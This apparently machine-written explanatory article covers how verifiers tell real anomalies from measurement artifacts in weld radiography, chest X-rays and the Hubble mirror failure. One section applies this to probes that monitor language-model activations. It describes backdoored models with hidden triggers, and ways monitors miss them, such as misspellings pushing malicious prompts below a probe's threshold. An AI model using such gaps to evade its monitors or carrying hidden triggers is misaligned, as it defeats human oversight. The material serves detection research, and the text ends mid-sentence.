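# How AI verifiers can tell genuine anomalies from measurement artifacts

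## What must a verifier decide when it meets something unusual?

Anomaly verification means finding out what caused an indication, which is any unusual instrument reading that needs explaining. Inspectors do this in nondestructive testing, where they examine welds, castings and pipes without cutting them open, and engineers now do it when they monitor the internal workings of AI models. The verifier may be a person, a program or an AI model. The cause is hard to judge because a fault in the object, a harmless feature of the object and a fault in the measurement can all produce nearly the same reading.

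An inspector can check a weld by placing film behind the welded plate and sending X-rays through the metal. The film comes out darker where there is less metal, because more radiation reaches it. If the developed film has a thin dark line along the weld, the line may be a crack. It may also be an intended change in thickness. Inspection Trends (2011), a magazine of the American Welding Society, gives the example of a weld designed to penetrate only part of the joint, which on film resembles a weld that should have gone all the way through and did not. Or the metal may be sound, and a fingernail may have scratched the film during loading.

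### Interpretation comes before evaluation

Hellier (2020), in *Radiographic Image Interpretation*, sets out the order in which inspectors deal with such a line. At the start it is only an indication. Interpretation then determines what is causing it, and Hellier allows three answers:

- A **false** indication comes from the imaging process, as the scratch does. The more general word is artifact.
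- A **nonrelevant** indication comes from something real but harmless in the object, such as the intended change in thickness. This is benign structure.
- A **relevant** indication comes from a discontinuity such as a crack. This is a genuine anomaly.

In the evaluation that follows, the inspector compares a relevant indication with the acceptance criteria, the written limits in a code or contract, and accepts or rejects the part.

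A relevant indication can still pass inspection. The 2024 edition of *Standard Terminology for Nondestructive Examinations*, from the international standards body ASTM, distinguishes flaws from defects. It defines a flaw as an imperfection that testing may detect and that is not necessarily grounds for rejection, and a defect as one or more flaws whose size, shape or location fails the criteria. A small gas pore in a weld, for example, is a real flaw that needs evaluation but may well be acceptable. Criteria also differ between industries, so the same pore might pass under one code and fail under another. An inspector who calls a line "too faint to matter" before anyone has established what it is has skipped ahead to evaluation.

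The official vocabulary has not always separated the steps. ASTM's 2024 text defines a nonrelevant indication as one whose cause "is not rejectable", a term that belongs to evaluation. It also counts false indications as nonrelevant, although its chart lists false, nonrelevant and relevant as separate outcomes. In February 2025 the responsible committee opened a revision, *WK93725* (2025), to make the interpretation step explicit and address objections to the word "rejectable".

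Treating artifacts like benign structure does little harm if the only question is whether to scrap the part, but it can lead an inspector to dismiss an indication (close it without further investigation) too soon. An inspector who recognises an intended change in thickness has learned about the metal at that spot, but one who correctly identifies a scratch on the film may still not know what the metal beneath looks like. According to Inspection Trends, most codes forbid an artifact in the area of interest if it could hide a discontinuity or be mistaken for one, so the inspector may have to take the picture again.

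### Why one anomaly score is not enough

Many automated detectors give each reading a single score for how unusual it looks and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A crack, a designed step and a scratch can all score equally high, so the score does not indicate the cause. Moving the threshold does not help, because a stricter one discards faint cracks along with faint scratches.

Telling the causes apart usually requires evidence from outside the original reading. *Assessing Mottled Indications When Digitally Radiographing Austenitic Stainless Steel Welds* (Wenzig, 2022) describes a half-inch weld whose radiograph showed a mark that a competent reader could have taken for incomplete penetration, one of the more dangerous weld flaws. The image met the code's quality requirements. The inspectors gathered evidence that rescoring the image could not have supplied. They repeated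 the exposure with iridium-192, a source of more energetic radiation, and the mark disappeared. Ultrasonic testing from both faces of the plate also found no flaw.

The same case does not fit neatly into the three classes. Wenzig traces the mark to the coarse grain of the weld metal combined with low X-ray energy, and files it as nonrelevant. Jemian (1985), in *On the Determination of the Origin of Linear Anomaly in the Macrostructure*, studied similar lines for NASA in welds of the alloy used for the space shuttle's external tank. Inspectors called them "enigmas". The lines looked like serious defects, but inspectors who cut through the metal found none. Jemian attributed them to real fine structure in the weld and to the way that structure absorbs and diffracts X-rays, so they come partly from the object and partly from the measurement. The choice of label is to some extent a convention,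 but whether a defect is present is a question of fact. Jemian wrote that the effect on the weld's properties was unknown, though he expected it to be minor.

### "Unresolved" as a verdict

Sometimes the available evidence does not identify a cause. Petrie and Hellier (2016), in *Human Factors Affecting Disagreements Among Interpreters*, report an early study in which five certified interpreters read 350 radiographs and agreed about the discontinuity on 238 of them, or 68%. They write that interpreters in the field disagree most about tight, planar flaws such as narrow cracks, which are also the most critical. Some of this disagreement comes from differences in skill. In a later comparison on 96 radiographs, interpreters from a unified training programme still disagreed on 17%, compared with 44% for those who had learned by apprenticeship.

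Nor does agreement show that the readers are right. Hellier and Petrie (2016), in *Variances and Human Factors in Radiographic Image Interpretation*, work through a flaw of about 0.5 mm in a steel plate 25.4 mm thick, which a qualified interpreter has roughly a 0.2 chance of detecting. If two interpreters work independently, the chances are:

- both detect it: 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04
- both miss it: 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64
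- they disagree: 0.32

They agree 68% of the time, and in sixteen of every seventeen agreements both are wrong.

A verifier therefore needs a fourth verdict, "unresolved". Artifact, benign structure and genuine anomaly are causes of the line, while "unresolved" describes the state of the evidence. It also leads the verifier to seek more evidence or another opinion. Hellier notes that many disputed images can be settled by taking another radiograph, preferably with a better technique, and an independent specialist often settles disputes between interpreters. A verifier without this option has to file doubtful cases under one of the other verdicts, and nobody will look again at those it files as artifacts. The verdict can be overused, since a verifier that resolves nothing is useless. How much evidence is enough to settle a case depends on the probabilities and the consequences of error.

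### The same causes in an AI model

A language model is a neural network that processes text through a series of layers. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers for every word or word fragment, 4,096 of them in the model Mistral-7B. These numbers are the model's activations. They have no labels, but engineers can train a small classifier, a probe, to read a particular property from them, for instance whether a user's prompt is harmful. The commonest kind computes a weighted sum:

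*s* = *w* · *z* + *b*

Here *z* is the list of activations after rescaling to a common range, *w* is a list of weights learned from labelled examples, and *b* is a constant. The probe raises an alarm when the score *s* reaches a threshold *T*. In the weld inspection analogy, the probe corresponds to the X-ray film and the prompt to the weld.

An artifact arises when the instrument drifts. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set the threshold *T* so that a probe flagged about 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the underlying model without changing the probe or *T*. The updated model computes somewhat different activations for the same prompts, so the probe's scores change. In the comparison with the largest change, out of 18, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12% on the same prompts.

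Benign structure can come from something as ordinary as a typing error. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) asked a model for the capital of "Crance". The model answered that the user probably meant France, and that the capital is Paris. Yet the activations at the end of the prompt, treated as a vector, pointed 44.2 degrees away from where they point for the correctly spelled question, which is more than the average of 34.6 degrees between two entirely different prompts. The shift is real, and a detector of unusual activations could reasonably flag it, but it is irrelevant to a monitor for harmful intent. For a spelling checker it would be the genuine anomaly, because relevance depends on what the inspection is for. On the probe that David and colleagues tested, typing errors mostly caused missed detections rather than false alarms, by lowering the scores of malicious prompts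 below the threshold, though they also raised the scores of some harmless prompts.

The genuine anomaly in this scheme is a hidden trigger, or backdoor. Someone trains a model to behave normally until a particular cue appears in its input, and then to do something its supervisors do not expect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports tests on eight backdoored models. In all eight, inputs containing the trigger were clearly distinguishable from ordinary inputs, but a verifier cannot count on this. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examines triggers that make a model switch language and finds that some work through the same internal components that handle natural French and German, so a genuine anomaly of this sort may hardly look unusual inside the model. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) adds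 that anomalous behaviour need not come from a rare codeword, so a verifier that searches only for codewords could miss other anomalies.

Evaluation is a separate step here too. Once a verifier has established that a phrase makes a model switch from English to French, somebody still has to decide whether that is a reason to withdraw the model.

### Counting the errors

A verifier can raise a false alarm over a case with no genuine anomaly, or make a wrongful dismissal by closing a genuine anomaly as an artifact or benign structure. According to Hellier, false alarms in industrial work lead to needless repairs and delay, while missed flaws lead to product failure and possibly injury.

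The table illustrates the standard measures with the rates Shire and Kim measured for the updated model above. It applies those rates to an imagined stream of 10,000 prompts, 100 of them harmful, and treats the probe as the whole verifier, so a prompt the probe passes counts as dismissed.

| | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | All |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the update: flagged | 40 | 100 | 140 |
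| Before the update: passed | 60 | 9,800 | 9,860 |
| After the update: flagged | 79 | 1,497 | 1,576 |
| After the update: passed | 21 | 8,403 | 8,424 |

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the verifier flags. The update raises it from 1% (100 of 9,900) to 15% (1,497 of 9,900). Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of genuine cases that the verifier flags, and it rises from 40% to 79%. Together the two rates make up the operating point, which describes how the detector behaves at the threshold in use. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are genuine. Although the updated probe catches more harmful prompts, its precision falls from 29% (40 of 140) to 5% (79 of 1,576).

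Precision also depends on how common the thing a detector looks for is among the cases it checks, as Statistical Engineering's *False Positives* points out for crack inspection. If 1,000 of the 10,000 prompts were harmful instead of 100, the pre-update probe would flag about 396 harmful prompts and 91 harmless ones at the same operating point, and its precision would be 81% instead of 29%.

A widely used measure, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not depend on any single threshold. It is the area under the curve of recall plotted against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from its strictest setting to its loosest. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen genuine case scores above a randomly chosen other case, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In the example, AUROC moved from 0.9170 to 0.9112, a change most people would ignore,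 while the false-positive rate rose fifteenfold. This can happen because raising every score by the same amount leaves the ranking, and therefore AUROC, unchanged, but moves every case that was just below *T* above it. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports AUROC above 0.94 for several detectors on a simple, well-learned trigger, but that figure alone does not determine how many false alarms any of them would raise in use.

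None of these measures shows why an alarm was false. The false-positive rate counts alarms from a drifting threshold and alarms from misspelled words together, though they need different remedies. Shire and Kim brought the false-positive rate back to its target, in the nine comparisons where they tried it, by re-setting the threshold on stored harmless prompts. David and colleagues found that re-setting the threshold could not by itself undo the damage from typing errors, and had to change where the probe reads the activations. If the cause is a hidden trigger, an engineer who adjusts the threshold until the alarm stops has wrongly dismissed a genuine anomaly.

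## How do radiographers tell an artifact from a real finding?

A radiograph is a shadow picture made by X-rays travelling in straight lines from a source, through an object, to film or a detector. NASA's *Classroom Training Handbook*, a 1960s text for inspectors of space vehicles, explains that how much X-ray a material absorbs depends on its density as well as its thickness. So in a chest radiograph, the lungs, which are mostly air, look dark and the ribs look white.

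If the source is at distance *a* from a feature and distance *b* from the film, the feature's shadow is *b*/*a* times as wide as the feature. A pore 2 mm wide and halfway to the film casts a 4 mm shadow, while the same pore almost touching the film casts one of about 2 mm. The shadow also shifts when the source moves sideways. Marks from the film or the detector do not follow these rules, which is one way to recognise them.

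Radiographers record the shadow in three main ways. Film carries a light-sensitive emulsion, usually on both sides, and chemicals develop the image. Computed radiography (CR) uses a phosphor-coated plate that stores X-ray energy. A reader moves the plate past a laser, which makes the phosphor release its energy as light, one line at a time. A light guide carries this light to a sensor, and bright light then erases the plate for reuse. Integrated digital detectors (DR) have an array of elements, often millions, that turn X-rays into electrical signals without a separate reading step. With CR and DR, a workstation then finds the edges of the picture, sets its brightness and contrast, and usually sharpens it.

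### Artifacts by the step that creates them

Faults in CR systems can produce artifacts that look like serious disease, such as calcifications or collapsed lungs, according to *Hardware and software artifacts in storage phosphor radiography* (1991). *Artifacts in Digital Radiography* (Jiménez, Armbrust and colleagues, 2008), a review for veterinary radiologists, sorts 25 artifacts by the step that creates them. The table gives two examples for each step.

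| Step | Artifact | What happens | What appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before exposure | Cracked CR plate | Rough handling or wear damages the plate | White lines or dots, often near the edge |
| Before exposure | Phantom image | An erased plate lies unused for days and the old image returns | A faint earlier picture over the new one |
| During exposure | Upside-down cassette | X-rays cross the back of the plate's holder first | The pattern of the backing, such as circles and lines |
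| During exposure | Planking | Amplifiers for different detector sections respond unequally to heavy exposure | Sharp-edged rectangles in different greys |
| After exposure | Light leak | Room light releases stored energy before the plate reaches the reader | A lighter, grainy area |
| After exposure | Fading | The stored energy decays over days | A lighter, poorer picture |
| Readout | Dirty light guide | Dirt blocks light at one point while the plate moves past | A white line along the direction of travel |
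| Readout | Skipped scan lines | A jolt or power dip interrupts the plate's movement | A shortened picture with a break across the direction of travel |
| Workstation | Moiré pattern | Lines of the grid that absorbs scattered X-rays interfere with the pixel spacing | Straight or wavy stripes |
| Workstation | Überschwinger | Sharpening exaggerates the contrast at an edge | A dark halo around metal |

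Ten of the 25 artifacts arise before exposure, after exposure or at readout. All ten occur in computed radiography (CR), because only CR uses a loose plate that people must store, carry and feed into a reader.

A reader who learned on film may look for the wrong sign of an error in a digital image, because the same error can have opposite effects on different media. Room light darkens film but lightens a CR image, since it drains energy from the plate. Two exposures on one film usually make it too dark. Digital systems adjust brightness over such a wide range that, in an example from Jiménez and colleagues, two superimposed images of a dog's chest did not look overexposed.

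### Five mechanisms and the marks they leave

The elements of a DR detector differ slightly in sensitivity, so even a picture of nothing would come out uneven. Flat-field correction removes the unevenness with two reference pictures, a dark frame taken without X-rays and a flat frame taken with X-rays but no object. *Image quality evaluation of imaging skins, a novel stretchable X-ray detector* gives the usual formula for each pixel:

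corrected = *m* × (raw − dark) / (flat − dark)

Here *m* is the average of (flat − dark) over the whole detector. Suppose that (flat − dark) is 1,000 everywhere and that a uniform steel plate gives (raw − dark) = 500. The corrected value is then 500 everywhere. If a leftover trace of an earlier picture raises (flat − dark) by 5% in one small patch, the corrected value there falls to 500 × 1,000 / 1,050, or about 476, and the patch looks lighter than its surroundings. Any such error in the flat frame appears as a negative in the same place in every later image until someone recalibrates the detector.

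Damaged detector lines also stay in one place. *A Ring Artifact Correction Method* explains that defective pixels do not respond in proportion to the X-rays, so flat-field correction does not work on them. They can form dots, clusters or whole rows and columns, and software usually fills the gaps from neighbouring pixels. *Artifacts Found During Quality Assurance Testing of Computed Radiography and Digital Radiography* (Honey and Mackenzie, 2009) collects examples from five years of performance tests. Some are damaged lines that affected the lines beside them, so the visible stripe may be wider than the fault. A real crack is unlikely to run exactly along a pixel column, and cracks are even less likely to do so in two patients or welds in a row.

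Image retention, or lag, occurs when a detector holds a trace of a high-exposure picture, which can then appear faintly in the next one. AuntMinnie's *Image artifacts degrade digital radiography performance* reports that the Mayo Clinic told its technologists to wait at least a minute between high-exposure, high-contrast pictures so that the detector could recover. Some manufacturers' software later reduced the lag until the clinic could no longer measure it. A radiographer who suspects lag can check whether the shapes match the previous picture from that detector. Time also helps distinguish lag from the phantom image on a neglected CR plate, because lag fades while the phantom image grows stronger over days.

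Static marks are film artifacts. *T.O. 33B-1-1*, a US military inspection manual, describes a sharp, black "chicken-track" pattern that appears when someone pulls film too quickly from its paper cover. According to Baker Hughes' *Which errors might occur during film exposure or handling?*, discharge marks are a particular problem when the air is dry.

The shade of a pressure mark can show whether it was made before or after exposure. Baker Hughes notes that bending a film between two fingers can leave a small crescent, which is light if the film was bent before exposure and dark if it was bent afterwards. Scoring the film's envelope with a pointed object likewise leaves a light line if done before exposure and a dark line if done after. So if the thin dark line along a weld is a scratch, it was probably made after exposure, when someone was unloading or processing the film, rather than during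 loading.

### Tests that isolate a cause

Before reading a weld radiograph, an inspector checks whether it could have shown a flaw. The inspector looks for the holes in an image quality indicator, or penetrameter, a small plaque that the radiographer includes in the picture. NAVSEA, the US Navy's ship engineering command, defines quality levels by the smallest hole that must be visible. At level 2-1T, the plaque may be no thicker than 2% of the material, and a hole as wide as the plaque is thick must show. For a plate 25 mm thick, that hole is at most 0.5 mm wide.

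If the hole is missing, the image is too poor to judge the weld, even if the film looks clean. If the hole is visible, the inspector can rule out a gross loss of contrast or sharpness, but not a local artifact elsewhere on the film. Wenzig's stainless steel weld passed this check and still appeared to have a flaw. Seeing a round hole also doesn't mean that a narrow crack at an awkward angle would have been visible.

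The simplest test for film needs only a lamp. Baker Hughes advises looking across the film at a low angle towards the light and comparing its two surfaces. X-rays pass through both layers of emulsion and usually leave the same image in each, while a processing fault often affects just one and changes how that surface reflects light. A dull streak on one side is good evidence of a processing or handling fault, but its absence is much weaker evidence of a real finding, because stray X-rays, heat and age can fog both layers, and a double exposure also affects both.

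Radiographers can also check for causes that do not involve X-rays by developing a film that was never exposed to them. *T.O. 33B-1-1* recommends this when light may have leaked in at the corners of a film holder. If the unexposed film has the same dark patch, neither the X-rays nor the object can have caused it. If the film is clean, the holder probably did not leak this time, but it may have leaked last time. A clean film also does not rule out faults that need X-rays to appear, such as scatter from a wall behind the film.

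The digital counterpart is an image of a uniform field, taken with either nothing or a plain block in the beam. Any structure in the image then comes from the equipment. Honey and Mackenzie found all their artifacts on images of this kind or of test objects, including ones caused by a failing amplifier, a detector whose layers were separating and a CR plate that the reader's suction cups had damaged. The *ACPSEM position paper* on quality assurance for general X-ray equipment recommends a more sensitive version, which maps how much pixel values vary within each small region rather than the values themselves. It recommends this test when equipment enters service and every two years after that. A physicist investigating a suspicious mark would want a new image rather than one from an earlier test.

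Even a new image can mislead if it is taken soon after calibration. In *GE Pristina Flat Field Uniformity*, a message to other medical physicists, Palmer (2026) describes a mottled pattern that kept appearing in uniform-field tests of a breast X-ray unit. The pattern disappeared after an engineer recalibrated the unit, but it came back about a day later. The unit would have passed if Palmer had tested it only on the day of the calibration. The engineer also told Palmer that the manufacturer's experts thought the artifacts would not affect clinical images. They may be right, but the uniform-field test cannot settle this because it shows only that the equipment produces a certain pattern. A mark on a patient's image can be attributed to that pattern only if its position and shape match.

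Repeating an exposure with nothing changed separates temporary causes from lasting ones, but it can't always tell an artifact from a real flaw, because some artifacts last. Jiménez and colleagues note that when data transfer has failed because of a loose cable, an immediate repeat will often be clean. A cracked plate or a dead column will show up again, just as a real flaw would.

The radiographer learns more by changing one thing at a time. If a new plate removes the mark, the old plate is the likely cause. If a new plate in the same reader still gives a white line along the direction of travel, the dirt is probably in the reader. Imaging a different object on the same plate can also help locate the fault. Jiménez and colleagues show a small white spot on pictures of a dog's foreleg and paw, both from one CR plate, and the spot kept appearing until someone cleaned the plate. NAVSEA requires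 a record of the source's position, the approximate angle of the beam, the film type and the screens for every weld radiograph, so a radiographer can change one of these and keep the others the same.

Radiographers can move the source sideways and check whether the mark shifts as a real feature's shadow would. If the source is at height *d* above the detector and moves sideways by *s*, the shadow of a feature at height *h* moves in the opposite direction by *s* × *h* / (*d* − *h*). With the source 700 mm up, a sideways move of 100 mm shifts the shadow of a pore 10 mm above the detector by about 1.4 mm. A mark caused by the detector stays in the same place on it, so a shift of the predicted size is strong evidence that the feature lies inside the object.

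If the mark vanishes at the new angle, though, that doesn't prove it was an artifact. Radiographs show flat, thin flaws well only when the beam runs along them, and NASA's handbook warns that layered flaws lying across the beam often go undetected. Tilting the beam can therefore make a real crack disappear, and the most dangerous flaws are likely to disappear this way. A better plan is to return to the first angle with a different film or detector, and then to use a method such as ultrasound that does not depend on X-ray shadows.

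Radiographers can check for workstation artifacts without a new exposure by processing the stored data again. In one example from Jiménez and colleagues, an image of a cat's abdomen had poor contrast because the system had processed it as a chest. Processing it with the right setting restored the contrast. Reprocessing can expose a fault in display or sharpening, but it cannot recover data that the detector never captured.

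### A skin fold or a collapsed lung

One well-documented artifact produces nearly the same line on a chest X-ray as a pneumothorax, a dangerous condition in which air collects between the lung and the chest wall and the lung partly collapses. In a pneumothorax, the membrane on the lung's surface, the visceral pleura, appears as a thin white line with dark air beyond it. A doctor may have to push a tube through the chest wall to let the air out.

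A fold of skin can imitate that line. When a patient is too ill to stand, staff slide the plate behind the patient's back, and the patient may then slip down and bunch up loose skin against it. The fold might count as benign structure in the three-way scheme because the skin is real, but radiologists generally call it an artifact because it results from how staff took the image. The fold absorbs extra X-rays and appears as a pale band. The Mach band effect, an optical illusion that exaggerates contrast at a boundary, then makes the strip outside the fold look darker, as if it held air.

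The mechanism suggests where the two should differ:

- **Edge or line.** The pleura is less than 1 mm thick and sharp on both sides, according to Radiopaedia's *Skinfold artifact*, an entry in an online radiology reference. A fold is a broad band that fades gradually towards the middle of the chest and stops abruptly on the outer side.
- **Vessels beyond it.** Lung tissue continues behind a skin fold, so blood vessels usually remain visible past the edge. In a pneumothorax there is only air there.
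- **Course.** A fold can run on past the ribs or down over the abdomen. The pleura cannot leave the chest. *Thoracic abnormal air collections in patients in the intensive care unit* adds that folds often come in twos or threes.
- **Repeat view.** A fold depends on how the skin was lying, so it may vanish when the patient moves.

The vessels are the least reliable of these signs because they can mislead in both directions. *Pneumothorax or Skin Fold?* describes a fold with no visible lung markings beyond it, and Radiopaedia notes that some markings may remain visible when a pneumothorax is confined to a pocket. The course of the line is better evidence for dismissing a suspected pneumothorax, because a pleural line cannot cross the chest wall. But a line that stays within the chest may be either a fold or a pneumothorax, and identifying one line as a fold does not rule out a small pneumothorax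 elsewhere on the same film.

A sensible second test is a standing picture with the patient facing the detector and hugging it. Radiopaedia's *Skin fold mimicking pneumothorax* explains that folds tend not to occur in this position, because the back is free and the posture stretches loose skin. But patients with severe injuries usually have to lie down. *Occult pneumothorax in patients with blunt chest trauma* points out that pictures taken lying down can miss air that a CT scan would find, so a clean repeat in that position does not rule out a collapsed lung.

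*Pseudo-Pneumothorax Due to Skin Folds in a Patient With Pneumonia* (Jalamneh, Taher and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which several kinds of evidence led a doctor to dismiss an apparent pneumothorax. A chest X-ray of a 64-year-old woman with a cough showed lines on both sides, even though she had been facing the detector. Her doctor considered inserting chest tubes at once. But she had no chest pain, her oxygen saturation was 97%, and air was entering both lungs well, so the doctor examined her again and ordered another X-ray. The second X-ray didn't show the lines, and the first had shown vessels beyond them. She was treated for pneumonia and went home three days later.

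*Misinterpretation of a skin fold artifact as pneumothorax on the chest x-ray* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes a different outcome for a 72-year-old man in Korea, who had fallen and broken ribs on both sides, his spine and his pelvis. Blood had collected on both sides of his chest, and doctors drained it through tubes. They removed the right tube on the sixth day. On the eighth, a follow-up x-ray showed a curved line on the right. The team suspected a new pneumothorax and put a tube back in at the bedside.

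No air came out. A picture the next day showed no pneumothorax, and the team asked the radiologists, who identified the line as a skin fold. The team then removed the tube. Another picture on the tenth day showed several curved lines on the right that ran down over the upper abdomen, where the pleura does not extend.

The clean picture after the tube went in would prove little by itself, because a working tube would also have cleared a real pneumothorax. The absence of escaping air is stronger evidence, and the radiologists' reading of the line's shape did not depend on the tube. The original suspicion was reasonable, since a pneumothorax is quite plausible in a man with broken ribs who has just lost a chest tube. According to the report, the urgency of trauma care makes such mistakes more likely. The mistake happened here because the evidence that could have distinguished a pneumothorax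 from an artifact came after the treatment.

Waiting for that evidence is not always safe. *A Skinfold Imitating a Pneumothorax* (Alayyan, Hammad and Majeed, 2024) describes a patient in whom CT ruled out a suspected collapsed lung. It recommends ultrasound or CT, provided the patient's circulation is stable. Ultrasound is quick but depends on the operator's skill, while CT is the reference test. An unnecessary chest tube can also do great harm. Jalamneh and colleagues cite an earlier patient whose skin fold led to a chest tube, an injured blood vessel and cardiac arrest. They add that nobody knows how often folds lead to needless procedures, and that such cases are probably under-reported.

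### Why a named cause is better grounds for dismissal

On an X-ray of a leg with a metal implant, a dark band around the metal can come from image sharpening, which often produces such bands, or from disease in the surrounding bone. The two can look alike, so noting that the band "looks like an artifact" barely helps a reader tell which it is.

"Überschwinger" is a more useful diagnosis because it is much easier to prove wrong. According to Jiménez and colleagues, the halo has the same thickness all the way round, follows the contour of the metal and appears at other similar edges in the picture. It also weakens when the radiographer turns the sharpening down. If the band is wider at one end, a second screw has no halo, or the band survives with the sharpening off, that counts against the diagnosis. If all the predictions hold, disease is unlikely, because it would rarely produce a band that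 has an even width around every piece of metal and fades when a software setting is changed.

A line's direction can also help identify its cause. A dirty light guide produces a line along the plate's path through the reader, while skipped scan lines run across it. A white line across the path therefore cannot come from a dirty guide, even if it otherwise resembles the line a dirty guide would produce.

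A single cause that explains two separate marks on an image is more credible than two unrelated explanations, though it still needs to be tested. *Medical physics 3.0 versus 1.0* recounts how a radiologist at the MD Anderson Cancer Center complained in 2015 that the lines of the anti-scatter grid were too prominent on an image. Inspection also revealed white artifacts along the skin and the surfaces of the bones, which nobody had asked about. From experience, the physicists suspected that poor detector calibration had caused both.

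Radiographers can identify an artifact without fully explaining its physics. Jiménez and colleagues describe a "paradoxical overexposure effect", in which the most heavily exposed parts of a DR image turn lighter instead of darker, and say that its mechanism is undetermined. Radiographers can still predict that it will appear mostly outside the object, and can check whether a lower exposure reduces it. The same catalogue includes an artifact that has a plausible mechanism but that no one had produced experimentally. A CR plate and a reader designed for different wavelengths of light ought to give a pale or degraded picture. This mismatch is a weaker basis for dismissing an actual mark than the overexposure effect, because a prediction that could have failed matters more than a plausible mechanism.

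This also explains why naming an artifact is not enough. In a list of 25 artifacts, white dots or lines can mean a cracked plate, debris or dead pixels, so a reader who wants to dismiss a white line will nearly always find an entry that fits. The reader also has to check whether the named cause is present. NAVSEA's rules for welds require such a check even when the explanation for a questionable mark on the film is as ordinary as a bump or groove on the surface. The inspector has to verify the surface condition by eye and write it down.

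## When were real anomalies dismissed as artifacts, and why?

Blaming an instrument for a strange reading is reasonable only if the instrument has a fault and the fault is large enough to produce the reading. In 1981, two separate optical tests of the Hubble Space Telescope's main mirror showed signs of a real error. The engineers who made the mirror blamed the test equipment both times, without working out whether the equipment could be that far wrong.

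### The Hubble mirror

NASA launched Hubble in April 1990 and announced two months later that it could not focus properly. The telescope was supposed to focus 70% of a star's light within a circle of 0.1 arcsecond radius, but it spread that light over a radius of 0.7 arcseconds. A NASA board chaired by Lew Allen, director of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, traced the fault to the main mirror. According to the board's report, *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990), the 2.4 m mirror was too flat away from its centre and distorted reflected light by about 0.4 of a wavelength (a root-mean-square average), ten times the tolerance.

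The contractor, Perkin-Elmer, had shaped the mirror by repeatedly testing its surface with light and polishing away material where it was too high. Hubble's mirror is hard to test because it is not part of a sphere, so opticians put a set of small optics called a null corrector in the light's path. It bends the light so that a mirror of exactly the right shape looks spherical. The returning light forms a pattern of bright and dark bands, called fringes. These are straight and even when the mirror matches the null corrector, so curved fringes mean that one of the two is wrong.

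Perkin-Elmer relied on a reflective null corrector, made of two small mirrors and a lens. These had to be spaced correctly to within 10 micrometres, but the lens was 1.3 mm out of place, 130 times that limit. The records that would show why are missing, but the board thought the most likely explanation was that technicians set the spacing by reflecting light off the end of a metal rod through a small hole in a cap fitted over it. Some of the cap's non-reflective coating had broken away, so the light bounced off the cap instead of the rod. The adjusting screws then could not move the lens far enough to match the false measurement, so someone added spacers. Investigators who tried the procedure in 1990 with the original equipment found the mistake easy to make.

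The company polished the mirror to within 0.014 of a wavelength of the shape set by this instrument, but that shape was wrong.

Two other instruments showed the error. The inverse null corrector was a small unit that imitated a perfect mirror. Technicians swung it under the reflective null corrector before and after each session to check that instrument's alignment without using Hubble's mirror. In May 1981, Perkin-Elmer measured the curvature near the mirror's centre with the refractive null corrector, which was made only of lenses and tested the mirror independently of the reflective null corrector.

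| Instrument | What it was looking at | Fringes |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective null corrector | Hubble's mirror | Straight |
| Reflective null corrector | Inverse null corrector | Curved |
| Refractive null corrector | Hubble's mirror | Curved |

Anyone who trusted the reflective null corrector had to believe that the other two instruments were both faulty and happened to produce the same kind of distortion. A single fault in the reflective null corrector explains all three results. The fringes were straight because the mirror had been polished to match the faulty corrector.

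Perkin-Elmer's staff had a reason for discounting each result. They attributed the curved fringes from the inverse null corrector to spacing errors in its lenses. This was partly true, since the board found that a mistake in the design calculations had given the unit a small error. But the unit was still accurate to 0.14 of a wavelength, and the error in the fringes was about three times as large. The test procedure called for only the fringes near the centre, and nobody analysed the curved ones further out. The staff also considered the refractive null corrector less precise than the reflective one and therefore unreliable, but it was accurate to 0.02 of a wavelength, and the mirror's error was twenty times that.

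Perkin-Elmer's deeper mistake was to confuse precision with reliability. The company had concluded that only the reflective null corrector could measure the mirror to 0.01 of a wavelength, and that may well have been right. *Hubble Space Telescope SRM&QA Observations and Lessons Learned* (Rodney) reports that independent optical consultants called that corrector the logical choice if the company was going to use only one of the two. But a less precise instrument can still detect a large error. A kitchen scale accurate to 10 grams can show that a 500-gram parcel does not weigh 700 grams, even though it cannot distinguish 500 grams from 503.

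Perkin-Elmer's engineers called the reflective null corrector "certified" and the other two "uncertified". NASA's board found no definition of either term and no record that anyone had certified anything. Even so, the labels helped make the reflective null corrector the standard. The staff then blamed every disagreement on the other instrument, so no result from either of the other two could have exposed the fault.

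The way the project was run made the mistake hard to correct. Some technical staff worried that the curved fringes meant a flawed mirror, but their concerns went no further than the head of metrology and the division manager. Quality inspectors were not optical experts and could not enter the room where colleagues assembled the null correctors. An advisory group suggested simple tests for gross errors, but the project did not adopt them. Costs had risen several-fold and the telescope was threatened with cancellation. To save money, managers abandoned the final review of the mirror data and reassigned the team.

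The board admitted that it was judging with hindsight. A full test of the assembled telescope would have cost about as much as the optical assembly itself, and refusing to pay for that was defensible. But comparing results that the company already had would have cost very little. According to the consultants in Rodney's report, a proper cross-check would have shown discrepancies "too large to ignore". Eastman Kodak had made a backup mirror, which NASA did not fly, and tested it with two null correctors of different designs. The mirror matched both, and the board had every reason to think its shape was correct.

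### A glitch on top of a signal

The Hubble engineers mistook a real anomaly for an artifact. In August 2017 the gravitational-wave observatory LIGO did record an artifact, but it overlapped a real signal.

On 17 August 2017, gravitational waves from two merging neutron stars, the dense remnants of dead stars, passed through LIGO's two detectors, which use lasers to measure tiny distortions of space. The signal lasted about 100 seconds in both, but the automated search registered it only at Hanford, Washington, even though it was stronger at Livingston, Louisiana. *GW170817* (Abbott, 2017) reports signal-to-noise ratios, which measure how strongly the data match a predicted wave compared with the detector's noise, of 26.4 at Livingston, 18.8 at Hanford and 2.0 at Virgo, a less sensitive detector in Italy. The combined ratio, which is the square root of the sum of their squares, is about 32,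 and Livingston contributed roughly two thirds of that sum.

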